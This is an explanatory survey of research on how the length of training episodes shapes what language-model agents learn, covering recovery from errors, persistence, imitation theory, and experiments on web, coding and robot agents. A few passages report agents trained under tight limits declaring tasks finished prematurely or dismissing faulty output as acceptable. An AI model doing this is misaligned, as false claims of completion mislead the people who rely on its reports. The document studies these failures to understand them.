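# Skills that only long training episodes may teach AI agents

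## What is a training episode, and why might its length limit what an agent learns?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software. It runs a command, opens a web page or edits a file, reads the result and chooses its next action. Each pass through this loop is a turn. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model, including its tools, memory and control loop. A trajectory is the full record of what the agent observed, reasoned and did in one attempt at a task.

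Agents of this kind do better on short tasks than on long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes models that solve very hard problems in one go but, when the work runs for hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. Part of the explanation may be how long developers let each practice attempt run during training.

### How developers train an agent

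Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The team then trained it on roughly 1.9 trillion more, extended its context window to 512,000 tokens in stages, and mixed in recorded agent trajectories.

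In imitation training, also known as supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to reproduce the actions in such recordings, which usually come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has no recorded actions to copy and instead acts in an environment, such as a sandboxed computer or a simulated customer. A program scores the outcome, and the developer updates the model to make behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Imitation commonly comes before RL, but the K2 Team also added a round of imitation at the end, after training five copies of a model by RL on different kinds of work and merging them.

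In RL, an agent trains in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, from the start state to success, failure or a time-out. The training horizon is the maximum episode length a developer allows, in steps or tokens. In classic RL, the environment usually determines when an episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model ends its own response by emitting a stop marker, unless it reaches the limit first.

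Developers set limits partly because of hardware. *QUEST* (2026), which trained a research agent, capped runs at 100 turns. Even so, it had to split trajectories of more than 200,000 tokens into shorter sessions for training, because whole ones would not fit in the memory of its 16 graphics processors. Longer limits may also bring no further benefit. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents under a range of fixed limits on two benchmarks and found that success levelled off beyond a certain number of interactions.

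### The claim about episode length

Training may reach only what happens before an episode ends, so a skill that an agent needs only later would get no training signal. For the most common RL methods, this is nearly true by definition. After an episode, the update is a sum with one term for each action. Each term raises or lowers the probability of that action in that situation, in proportion to the score that followed. If the episode stopped at turn 50, the sum has no term for an action at turn 80.

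A limit also affects what the agent learns from the turns within it. If a software bug takes at least 80 turns to fix and the limit is 50, every attempt scores zero. GRPO, a widely used RL method, trains the agent using differences in score among several attempts at the same task. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* that there are no such differences when every attempt fails, so the agent learns nothing from the bug. If a bug takes 40 turns when all goes well, an attempt that goes wrong at turn 20, undoes the mistake by turn 35 and starts again will run out of turns. It scores zero, the same as an attempt that gave up at turn 20, so the training update does not favour careful recovery over giving up.

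Imitation training can also cut episodes short, because a developer may keep only the first K tokens of each recording. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) explains that the model then learns only from decisions that fit within those tokens. Wordy recordings lose more decisions than terse ones. The last steps of a long task, such as running final tests and submitting the result, are the most likely to be cut. *KLong* (2026), which describes an agent for very long tasks, deals with this by splitting long trajectories into pieces for imitation, and then raises the time limits in stages during RL.

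It is much less certain that an agent will fail to learn a skill just because training gives no direct signal for it. An agent can make a mistake and repair it within five turns. Pretraining text includes many accounts of projects that lasted for years, with their abandoned approaches and missed deadlines. A habit that earns reward in short episodes may also carry over to longer ones. For example, the QUEST agent keeps going past 200 turns in use, twice its training limit. Experiments are needed to show how far these sources make up for a missing signal, and the answer may well differ from one skill to another.

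### Four skills and a rival explanation

Four skills are the main candidates for what short episodes fail to teach. Recovery means noticing that something has gone wrong, undoing or repairing it, and still completing the task. Persistence means continuing to work usefully after a setback, whereas over-persistence means continuing when the task is done or the approach is hopeless. Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions caused a later success or failure, as when a test fails at turn 200 because of a database layout chosen at turn 3. Resource budgeting means dividing limited steps, tokens, money, time or memory among the parts of a task. Tang and colleagues' coding agent had some outside help with budgeting, because a second model that was improving the agent's harness added automatic reminders to reserve steps for checking and submission.

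The rival explanation is that agents cannot plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In its example of booking a flight, the plan might be to check times, baggage rules and airline reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. Execution is looking up and combining all that information without mistakes.

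Sinha and colleagues argue that a model which follows the right plan for many steps evidently knew the plan. They are replying to researchers who have taken failure on lengthened puzzles as a sign that models cannot reason. There is also evidence that models plan poorly. Chen and colleagues describe Plan-and-Act, a system whose designers observed that ordinary training does not teach language models to produce accurate plans. The designers trained a separate planner, which recovered much of the shortfall on long web-navigation tasks.

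The two explanations partly overlap. An agent that decides to keep ten steps for testing is planning, by the definition above, and recovery often requires a new plan. But the explanations predict different results when agents are given a correct plan. The plan should prevent most of their failures if they lack a general ability to lay out long sequences of steps, but most of the failures should remain if they lack recovery or persistence.

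### What "short" can mean

"Short training" may mean a short task, a short episode cut from a long task, or a short window over which rewards count. An episode of a short task ends after a few steps because the work is done, while an episode cut from a long task ends before the task is finished.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the difference matters, using a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. An agent that trained on 300-step episodes, and could observe how much time remained, learned to hurl itself forward just before the end. This works if the task ends at 300 steps, but in a longer task the robot would fall. The researchers then changed the scoring at the cut-off to include an estimate of the reward still to come from that position. An agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps hopped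 for at least a million steps, or two hours.

This result contradicts any simple version of the claim about episode length. But its reach is limited because hopping is repetitive. The situation at step 900,000 looks much like the one at step 100, which is hardly true of a software project. Language-model training also seldom includes an estimate of what would have happened after the cut-off. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all current methods rely on the episode's actual score, and one method they describe gives zero to any response that exceeds its token limit.

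The reward window is a separate setting. RL researchers multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1%. An agent could therefore practise in very long episodes and still learn almost nothing from their endings. This problem rarely arises for language models at present, because nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. The final score then counts in full for every action in the episode, so the episode limit is the constraint that matters.

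Episode length can also be measured in tokens, steps or turns, and these measures can differ widely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that leading models of the time produced between 13,000 and 31,000 tokens per question on recent mathematics competitions, depending on the model and the contest. Each answer took a single turn. Most of the web tasks in *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) need around six steps. A limit of five turns would not affect the mathematics training but would badly disrupt the web training, while a limit of 10,000 tokens would cut off a typical mathematics answer. A single turn can also contain many steps. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of a simple running sum in one turn.

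The time a task takes a person is another separate measure. Renaming a function across 300 files might take a person an afternoon but an agent only one command. Researchers still compare agents by their 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that an agent is likely to complete half the time.

A model that has practised only on single-turn mathematics therefore has the shortest possible training horizon in turns but a long one in tokens. In 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it can try an approach, find the flaw and start over, but it never gets to practise discovering that a command it ran an hour ago deleted a file, because it receives no feedback from outside its own text as it works.

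### Absent skills and unprompted ones

An agent that does not show a skill may still have it. Shen and colleagues tested this with a web agent built on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. The agent had up to 30 steps per task on a set of reproducible test websites. Whenever it said it had finished, they prompted it to pause and think again. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28% without any training. In one case, it realised that it had only found the address it was supposed to change.

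So the model could already check its work but did not do so habitually. The effect is small, because five percentage points on 62 test tasks is about three tasks. Repeated prompting also led the agent to replace some correct answers with wrong ones, and a prompt at the end cannot teach an agent to change its approach halfway through.

A model can also be capable of each action a skill requires without being able to carry out the whole skill. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after RL on multi-turn tasks. The researchers first measured how improbable the trained model's individual actions were under the original model. The mean was 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the original model's own actions, on a scale where higher means less probable. The original model could plausibly have taken most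 of the trained model's actions itself.

The result was very different for whole runs. For the trained model's successful runs, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228. This means that, given the same observations at each turn, the original model was less likely to produce such a run by a factor of roughly 10^99. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, since the figure for whole runs includes the reasoning text and the figure for single actions does not. Still, the result is consistent with RL mostly teaching a model to string together, reliably, moves it could already make. A developer who relies on short episodes to keep an agent from having a skill would need to know which of these cases applies, because a prompt can bring out a skill that training never rewarded.

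### How errors compound

Long tasks would be harder than short ones even if agents lacked no particular skill. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. Success falls below one half at 7 steps if the agent is 90% reliable per step, at 69 steps if it is 99% reliable, and at 693 steps if it is 99.9% reliable. More generally, Sinha and colleagues show that success falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Once reliability is high, small improvements in it therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks at the same success rate.

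The formula rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues adopt only for illustration. The first is that reliability stays constant, so step 60 is no more likely to go wrong than step 1, whatever happened in between. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, although later steps may also simply be harder. One reason to expect such a fall, given in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), is that an error at one step corrupts the material that all later steps build on, so pⁿ tends to overestimate success over long stretches.

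The second assumption is that the agent can't recover from errors, so a single one makes the whole task fail. Relaxing this assumption pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose an agent with 99% reliability repaired half of its errors without taking extra steps. Its effective reliability would be 99.5%, and its halfway point would move from 69 steps to 139. By this arithmetic, learning to repair half of its errors would help the agent as much as learning to make half as many.

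## Do short episodes teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes?

An agent can practise recovery only after something has gone wrong. What it learns therefore depends on how often it faces such situations in training, and on whether the episode lasts long enough for a repair to improve the outcome.

### Why good demonstrations contain few repairs

For imitation training, developers often keep only the recordings that ended in success. A competent demonstrator seldom makes mistakes such as editing the wrong file, so the recordings seldom show how to recover from them. When the less competent learner edits the wrong file, it has few examples to follow. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and each further error takes it further from what it saw in training. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation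 Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured it in coding agents and found that it grew worse as a run went on.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode length. If a learner departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, then over T steps the learner's expected total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. This is because the learner has a chance of about ε of going off course at each of the T steps, and in the worst case all the remaining steps, up to T of them, then go wrong.

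Mistakes do compound this badly in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. By the paper's formula, a learner with an error rate of 0.1% makes about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200. If its mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, it would average 0.1 and 0.2.

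*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the reward an imitator loses relative to its demonstrator can grow only in proportion to episode length, rather than with its square. The result applies to imitation trained with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual training objective for language models. It assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the demonstrator exactly, and that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. If the total reward is also bounded, as it is when a task ends in a single pass or fail, the lost reward does not grow with episode length at all.

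This is a serious objection to the idea that imitation must break down on long tasks. But the guarantee depends on the learner rarely departing from the demonstrator over a whole run, and it does not require the learner to know what to do after a departure. The conditions also may not hold when a small model imitates a much larger one, since the small model may be unable to match it. Foster and colleagues still expect training on the learner's own mistakes to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

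### Letting the learner get into trouble

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first learner to imitate it.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included. The expert may take some of the turns, with a probability that shrinks from round to round.
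3. For every situation that comes up, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the learner that performs best on a validation test.

The examples now include the expert's response to the learner's own errors. This lowers the bound on extra cost from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. u is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows. In that case, DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

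*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to coding agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert. At each turn either the learner or the expert acted, chosen at random, but the expert always supplied the training example. The smaller agent resolved 27.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, and the larger agent resolved 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those of the strongest alternative, in which the learner acted alone and the expert graded its choices token by token.

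Lauffer and colleagues changed the procedure so that the learner starts each run and the expert takes over for good at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the learner on the expert's part alone. Compared with ordinary imitation, the success rate on the same benchmark was 14% higher in relative terms for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% higher for a 32-billion-parameter one. Letting the expert finish makes it possible to test whether its corrections led to a solution, which original DAgger doesn't allow because it records one corrective action at a time.

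Both experiments measured how many problems the agents solved, not how many errors they repaired, so some of the gain may come from runs without errors, in which the learner handled its own style of work better.

### What recovery is worth

In a simple model of why the repair rate matters so much on long tasks, an agent is always in one of three states: on track, contaminated (its work contains an error it could still repair) or failed. Each step on track has a 2% chance of introducing an error. If the agent never recovers, the earlier formula pⁿ gives its chance of success, with p = 0.98. That chance falls below one half at 35 steps, the agent's half-life.

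Now suppose that at each step a contaminated agent has a 30% chance of repairing the error and a 10% chance of making it permanent. It then repairs three errors in four, and an error lasts 2.5 steps on average before it is repaired or becomes permanent. The agent makes errors as often as before, but only 0.5% of its steps on track now lead to failure, so the half-life quadruples to 139 steps of work.

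The better an agent already recovers from errors, the more a further improvement also helps. An agent that repairs half of its errors has a half-life of 69 steps, and one that repairs nine in ten has a half-life of 347.

All these numbers are illustrative. The model treats every error as equally easy to repair and leaves out self-conditioning, the tendency of language models to make more mistakes once their own mistakes are in the context.

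### Practising repair in short episodes

Two experiments suggest that ordinary RL mostly does not teach agents to repair their errors, even though doing so raises their scores.

In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to control a robot arm in a simulator that can save and restore its state at any moment. At each turn, the model sees a camera image and chooses to pick something up, put it down, move the arm out of the way or declare the task finished. They scripted three kinds of problem: a misplaced or wrongly chosen object, an arm that blocks the camera, and a missing object or container. They saved the state just after each problem occurred and began some of the training episodes there.

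The episodes were short. A task with N objects to move takes about 2N + 1 turns when all goes well, and the limit was 2N + 4. The researchers first trained the model to imitate demonstrations, some of which included recoveries, and then trained it by RL with or without the error-state starts. They tested the resulting models on ERR-Bench, a set of 1,503 starting points from tasks that the model had not seen. "Long" tasks have more than ten subtasks.

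| Training | Errors repaired | Success on short tasks | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.5% | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then RL without error-state starts | 39.1% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Imitation, then RL with error-state starts | 65.5% | 38.9% | 29.4% |

Without the error-state starts, RL achieved most of the available improvement on short tasks but almost none on long ones, and it did not improve recovery. This fits the three-state model, in which recovery matters more on longer tasks.

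Two details weaken the result. A third of the test episodes also began in an error state, so the success figures partly measure the same recovery skill as the repair rates. And about three-quarters of the difference in repair rates comes from the blocked camera, which is always fixed by the same single action, moving the arm away. The repair rate for that error was 89% after training with error-state starts and 29% without them. For misplaced or wrongly chosen objects, where the model must work out what is wrong, the rates were 40% and 28%.

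Repairing the error was also much easier than finishing the task. After full training, the model repaired the error and then completed the task without another error in only 22% of the recovery episodes.

Ordinary RL had a similar effect on agents that use software tools. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model multi-turn tasks such as customer service, and a stronger model marked each error and checked whether the agent later corrected it. Without special training, about 84% of runs contained an error, and the agent corrected 18.7% of its erroneous steps. Training with Reinforce++, a standard RL method, reduced the number of errors but left the share corrected almost unchanged.

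Li and Cai then added practice at recovery. Their method, ReflectPO, looks for points where attempts at the same task diverged and earned different scores, and for points where an agent got stuck in a loop. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, the software restores the environment to that point, and the agent continues with the hint in view. The training update removes the hint from the context so the agent learns to make the correction without it.

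ReflectPO raised the average benchmark score from 39.6% for the untrained model to 45.4%, while Reinforce++ reached 41.3%. About half of the improvement over Reinforce++ came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, and the rest from the recovery practice. But the share of errors repaired was only 21.2%, compared with 18.7% for Reinforce++. In the three-state model with a 2% error rate, that difference raises the half-life from 43 steps to 44. Most of the higher score must have come from making fewer errors or less damaging ones.

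A plausible reason ordinary RL neglects recovery is that avoiding errors is a more direct way to score well. As the agent improves, it also reaches error states less often, so it gets less practice recovering from them. Starting episodes in error states maintains that practice however good the agent becomes.

### When the agent can undo its actions

Some environments make recovery easier by letting an agent go back to an earlier state. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rewind action in four text-based environments: the puzzles MineSweeper and Sokoban, the household simulator ALFWorld, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. Each trial allowed 60 model calls in total.

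Access to the rewind action did not help by itself. An agent trained with GRPO, without practice at rewinding, did 0.5 to 3 percentage points worse on all four benchmarks when it could rewind. It used the action badly, and each rewind took up part of the budget.

Ye and colleagues therefore trained an agent to rewind, with a method called ReTRAIL. When the agent abandons an approach, it writes a short note on what it learned, returns to an earlier state and continues with the note in its context. Training compares different continuations from the same state to show which choices were better from that point on. It also rewards a note according to how much more progress the agent makes after the rewind than it made with the abandoned approach.

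With this training, the ability to rewind raised success from 58.8% to 63.5% on MineSweeper and from 76.6% to 87.5% on Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gain was 1.3 percentage points on tasks with short solutions and 7.8 on tasks with long ones.

Success on MineSweeper reached 95.3% when the agent could also go back after an outright failure, for up to three attempts within the same 60 calls. That figure overstates how well the method helps agents recover in general, because an agent that has just hit a mine knows where one of the mines is. Replacing the agent's notes with the raw record of the abandoned branch cut success to 69.7%, so the gain depended largely on drawing the right lesson from the failure.

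ReTRAIL shows that episodes of a few dozen steps can teach an agent when to abandon an approach and what to remember from it. Undoing the mistake is simple in this setting because a rewind restores the environment perfectly. A coding agent can use version control to restore its files almost as well, but an agent that has sent an email or made a payment has no comparable way to undo it.

### The objection from error-state starts

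These experiments are evidence against the claim that an agent needs long episodes to learn recovery. The robot model practised in episodes with only a few spare turns, and its repair rate was still 23 percentage points higher than with imitation. The researchers had saved the broken state, so the model could practise repairing it without first working through a long task.

Developers can choose an episode's length and its starting point separately. For example, a developer could save a software project at step 300, with a fault in it, and train an agent on the next 20 steps. The agent would then practise a situation that normally arises only late in a long task. Ordinary short episodes lack variety in their starting points. If every episode begins at the start of a task and ends soon afterwards, the agent rarely encounters problems that build up over hundreds of steps.

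For a language-model agent, however, the state includes its context as well as the files on disk. To start an episode realistically at step 300, the developer must also supply the record of the first 300 steps, or the notes and summaries that a scaffold would have kept. The model may then have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens in a 20-step training episode, so the short episode saves less compute than its step count suggests.

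### Backtracking inside a single answer

A second objection comes from training with no environment. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL on questions with checkable answers, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of reasoning and began to stop partway, re-examine earlier steps and try another approach. Each episode was a single turn, and a score for the final answer was enough to teach this behavior without scripted errors or a separate reward for corrections.

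Backtracking is unusually easy in a chain of reasoning, which is why plain RL strengthened recovery here when it did so little for tool-using agents. The faulty step is text in the model's own context, along with everything needed to check it, and the model can withdraw it by writing another sentence. If the token limit is generous, as it was for the mathematics answers described earlier, the model can still earn its reward after a false start. By contrast, an agent that deletes a file by mistake can't restore it just by writing that the deletion was wrong.

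The skill does not seem to carry over fully from one setting to the other. The Qwen3 model that repaired 18.7% of its errors was a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it acts. Li and Cai also cite a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. The robot model started from another small thinking model. On ERR-Bench, that starting model never moved the arm when the arm blocked the camera.

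Larger models did much better there without training in the simulator. Qwen3.8-Max repaired 58% of the errors and GPT-5.6 Sol 49%, although all models had only 500 tokens for thinking. General training can evidently teach much of the ability to recover. But the developers have not disclosed enough to show whether that ability came from training on single-turn reasoning, training on long agent episodes, or scale.

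Reasoning could help directly in at least one way. In an example from Li and Cai, a user wanted a budget equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converted the sum to dollars but entered 20,000 as the limit. At the next turn, it noted in its reasoning that this figure was in the wrong currency and reset the limit to 2,857.14. The repair took one call because the error was one turn old, its cause was still visible, and nothing else depended on it yet.

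### Errors that come to light much later

None of these experiments tested recovery from an error that an agent discovers hundreds of steps after making it. The robot episodes began immediately after the mistake. ReflectPO compared attempts over at most five steps after they diverged, ReTRAIL's trials ended after 60 calls, and Lauffer and colleagues' expert took over within 30 turns. Yet in the 95 failed runs studied in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the median gap between the original error and its visible symptom was two-thirds of the run's length.

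An agent needs more skills to recover from an old mistake than from one it notices immediately. Suppose a coding agent misreads a date format at step 5 and notices at step 300 that a report is wrong. It must trace the error back through work that looked correct at the time, find which later files depend on the mistake, and fix those without damaging the rest. Going back to step 5 would fix the cause but discard 295 steps of work, most of which may be sound.

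The u in DAgger's guarantee is then large. Even an expert who takes over just after step 5 may not notice the error, and one who takes over at step 300 has a lot to redo. Examples of the expert's behaviour still help, but the theoretical guarantee is now weak.

Episode limits also matter again when repairs are slow. In the three-state model, an agent that completes 100 steps of work makes and repairs about 1.5 errors in the process. If each repair takes three steps, the whole run takes about 105 steps. If each takes 100, the run takes about 250. A limit of 150 steps leaves ample room for the quick repairs but not enough for even one slow repair, so RL would reward runs with quick repairs and score runs with slow ones as failures.

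Starting an episode when the agent discovers the mistake would remove most of this problem, because the limit would only have to cover the repair and a test of it. The developer would still have to produce the broken projects. Inserting a scripted fault at step 5 is easy, but the 295 steps built on it have to be realistic agent work, which probably means running an agent to produce them. That long run would happen during data preparation, so the agent's training episodes could stay short.

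## Does episode length decide when an agent gives up?

An agent that notices a mistake still has to decide whether to keep working. In most scaffolds, the agent stops by taking an action, such as submitting an answer or declaring the task finished. Training can therefore make stopping more or less likely, as it can with any other action, such as clicking a link.

### How a step limit trains an agent to stop

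Suppose a web agent has found a possible answer after four steps, and such answers are right half the time. It can submit the answer at step 5, or it can spend up to eight more steps checking it and, if it is wrong, looking for another. The extra steps raise the chance of success to 90%. Before training, the agent chooses each option equally often.

One simple form of RL discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. With a 20-step limit, 25% of all attempts are successful quick answers and 45% are successful checked answers, so 64% of the training examples show the agent checking. With a 5-step limit, every attempt that includes a check runs out of steps, so all the training examples show the agent submitting its first answer. This method never penalises checking, but it stops training the agent to check. GRPO compares successes with failures, so with the 5-step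 limit it would directly lower the probability of checking.

The limit has this effect only if it is tight for the task and the habit carries over to settings where the agent has more time. The hopping robot described earlier could observe how much time remained, so it could learn to hurry only near the end. The instructions that Shen and colleagues gave their web agents do not mention a limit, so an agent trained under a tight one was not told that it could later slow down.

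### Web agents trained under different limits

Shen and colleagues used this simple form of RL to train Gemma 3 12B on WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop's management system and a map. They trained on 750 tasks, tested on 62, and limited training episodes to 5, 10 or 20 steps. Every agent had up to 30 steps in the tests.

The agent with the 5-step limit learned quickly at first, then got worse later in training. In the tests it often ended tasks too early, although it had 25 more steps than in training. The agent with the 20-step limit made longer runs but learned slowly. At first it favoured going back and clicking random links, because a single score at the end of a long run is a noisy signal of which actions helped. The limit mattered most in the shop's management system, where tasks require exploration and the agents with longer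 limits did better. The limit made little difference on the forum.

Part of the decline at 5 steps may be due to overfitting, because a tight limit produces fewer and shorter successes for the agent to learn from. A lower learning rate reduced the decline. But overfitting alone does not explain why the agent failed by stopping early in particular, while the mechanism above does.

The researchers then trained agents on a much larger scale, with 128,000 generated tasks, and tested them on WebVoyager, which has 427 tasks on 13 real websites. One agent had a fixed limit of 10 steps and another had a fixed limit of 30. For a third, the limit rose during training from 10 steps in the first round to 20 in the next two and 30 in the remaining nine. The researchers repeated the comparison on all 812 WebArena tasks, with agents trained separately for that benchmark. The last three columns below show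 results for individual WebVoyager sites.

| Training limit | WebVoyager | WebArena | Allrecipes | BBC | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% | 25.7% | 65.6% | 32.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% | 57.1% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Allowing longer episodes was not enough to teach the agent useful persistence. On WebVoyager, training with the fixed limit of 30 left it worse than no training at all. Its runs grew longer early in training as it began to explore aimlessly. *Are Multi-step Agents Overthinking?*, a blog post about the same experiments, suggests that one reason is that even successful long runs contain poor actions, and an agent that repeats them may not succeed again.

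The limit of 10 had the opposite effect. The agent's runs grew steadily shorter over training, and the blog post describes the agent as learning to declare success prematurely. Its average success rate still rose, mainly because some sites suit a direct approach. The rate more than doubled on Amazon but fell by 16 percentage points on the BBC's site. Each site has only about 33 tasks, so one task changes the rate by about three points, but both changes were much larger.

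Shen and colleagues also tracked two actions that agents use when they are stuck, which are going back to the previous page and opening Bing to start a new search. Under the limit of 10, the combined share of these actions fell throughout training. Under the rising limit, it began to grow once the limit reached 30, as did the length of the runs. The researchers report this share only relative to its value at the start of training and do not separate the two actions, so the size of the increase in backtracking is unclear. Some of the growth may also reflect a weakness, because when an action failed, the agent sometimes returned to Bing repeatedly instead of fixing the problem on the site where it occurred.

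One task shows a benefit of the change. The agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews, and report the highest baking temperature in its directions. Early in training, when the limit was short, it kept retrying the first recipe it found. After training with the longer limit, it moved to a second recipe when it could not close a pop-up. The second recipe gave no temperature, so the agent returned to the list and picked a third that met all the conditions.

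The agent also persisted where persistence did not help. On Amazon and GitHub, it scored about 26 points lower with the rising limit than with the fixed limit of 10. It searched other websites when the site's own filters and sorting would have been enough.

How fast the limit rises may matter too, but the measured difference was less than two of the 62 test tasks. A limit that went from 10 to 20 to 30 steps in the first three rounds gave a success rate of 32.3%. One that rose by one step per round, reaching only 19 after ten rounds, gave 29.5%, about the same as a fixed limit of 20.

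### Demonstrations cut at different lengths

A length limit can also affect persistence in imitation training, though through a different mechanism. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing command-line tasks. The researchers trained four versions on the same recordings, keeping at most the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3.2's output from each recording. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

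The training used no RL, so no attempt earned or lost reward by running out of time. But the version with the shortest cut-off was trained on the end of a recording only when the whole run was short, so its examples of declaring a task finished all came early. That probably taught it to end its own runs early.

| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after a visible error | Training time |
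|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 51 hours |

The rise from 61 to 83 successes after a visible error is, by itself, weak evidence that longer recordings teach an agent to carry on after a setback. Successes without any error rose faster, from 17 to 27, so successes after an error fell slightly as a share of the total, from 78% to 75%. The count also comes from a program that searches the terminal output for error messages and treats a mistyped command the same as a failed build. When the researchers labelled successes on 36 tasks by hand, the share in which the agent ran into the task's main pitfall and fixed it rose from 39% to 44%.

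Individual tasks give better evidence. One asks the agent to modernise the build of an old Fortran program, and the build has to fail before the agent can fix it. The version with the shortest cut-off succeeded in two of eight attempts, and the version with the longest in seven. Another task involves a bug in a program that collects data from a website. The 4,000-token version never recovered after seeing the bug. It dismissed the faulty output as acceptable, edited the report built from the data instead of the corrupted data file, or used up its remaining effort on an unrelated error. The 16,000-token version succeeded five times, and in four of those it saw the bug first and then repaired it, once after 22 turns. In a third task, neither version with a cut-off below 12,000 tokens cracked the password of an encrypted archive. The two versions with longer cut-offs did so in four and five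 attempts, with runs that averaged around 30 turns.

The total number of successes barely changed between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, but results improved on 11 of the 34 tasks and got worse on 13. The researchers attribute the losses partly to over-persistence. In the website task, the 8,000-token version succeeded in all eight attempts and the 16,000-token version in five. When the 16,000-token version failed, it had often written a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either corrected it over and over or introduced an error that broke the program. Its successful runs also took longer, averaging 12.7 turns compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token version.

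This evidence is more mixed than the label suggests. On the same task, the 12,000-token version succeeded only three times, so the decline does not consistently follow the cut-off. In the other main example, editing a file in the text editor Vim, the agent succeeded in five of eight attempts at 8,000 tokens and three of eight at 16,000, a difference that could be chance. Runs on that task were longest for the 4,000-token version, at 28 turns, although it should have been the quickest to give up. Some of the extra turns at 16,000 tokens may also come from long tasks that the agent had newly learned to finish.

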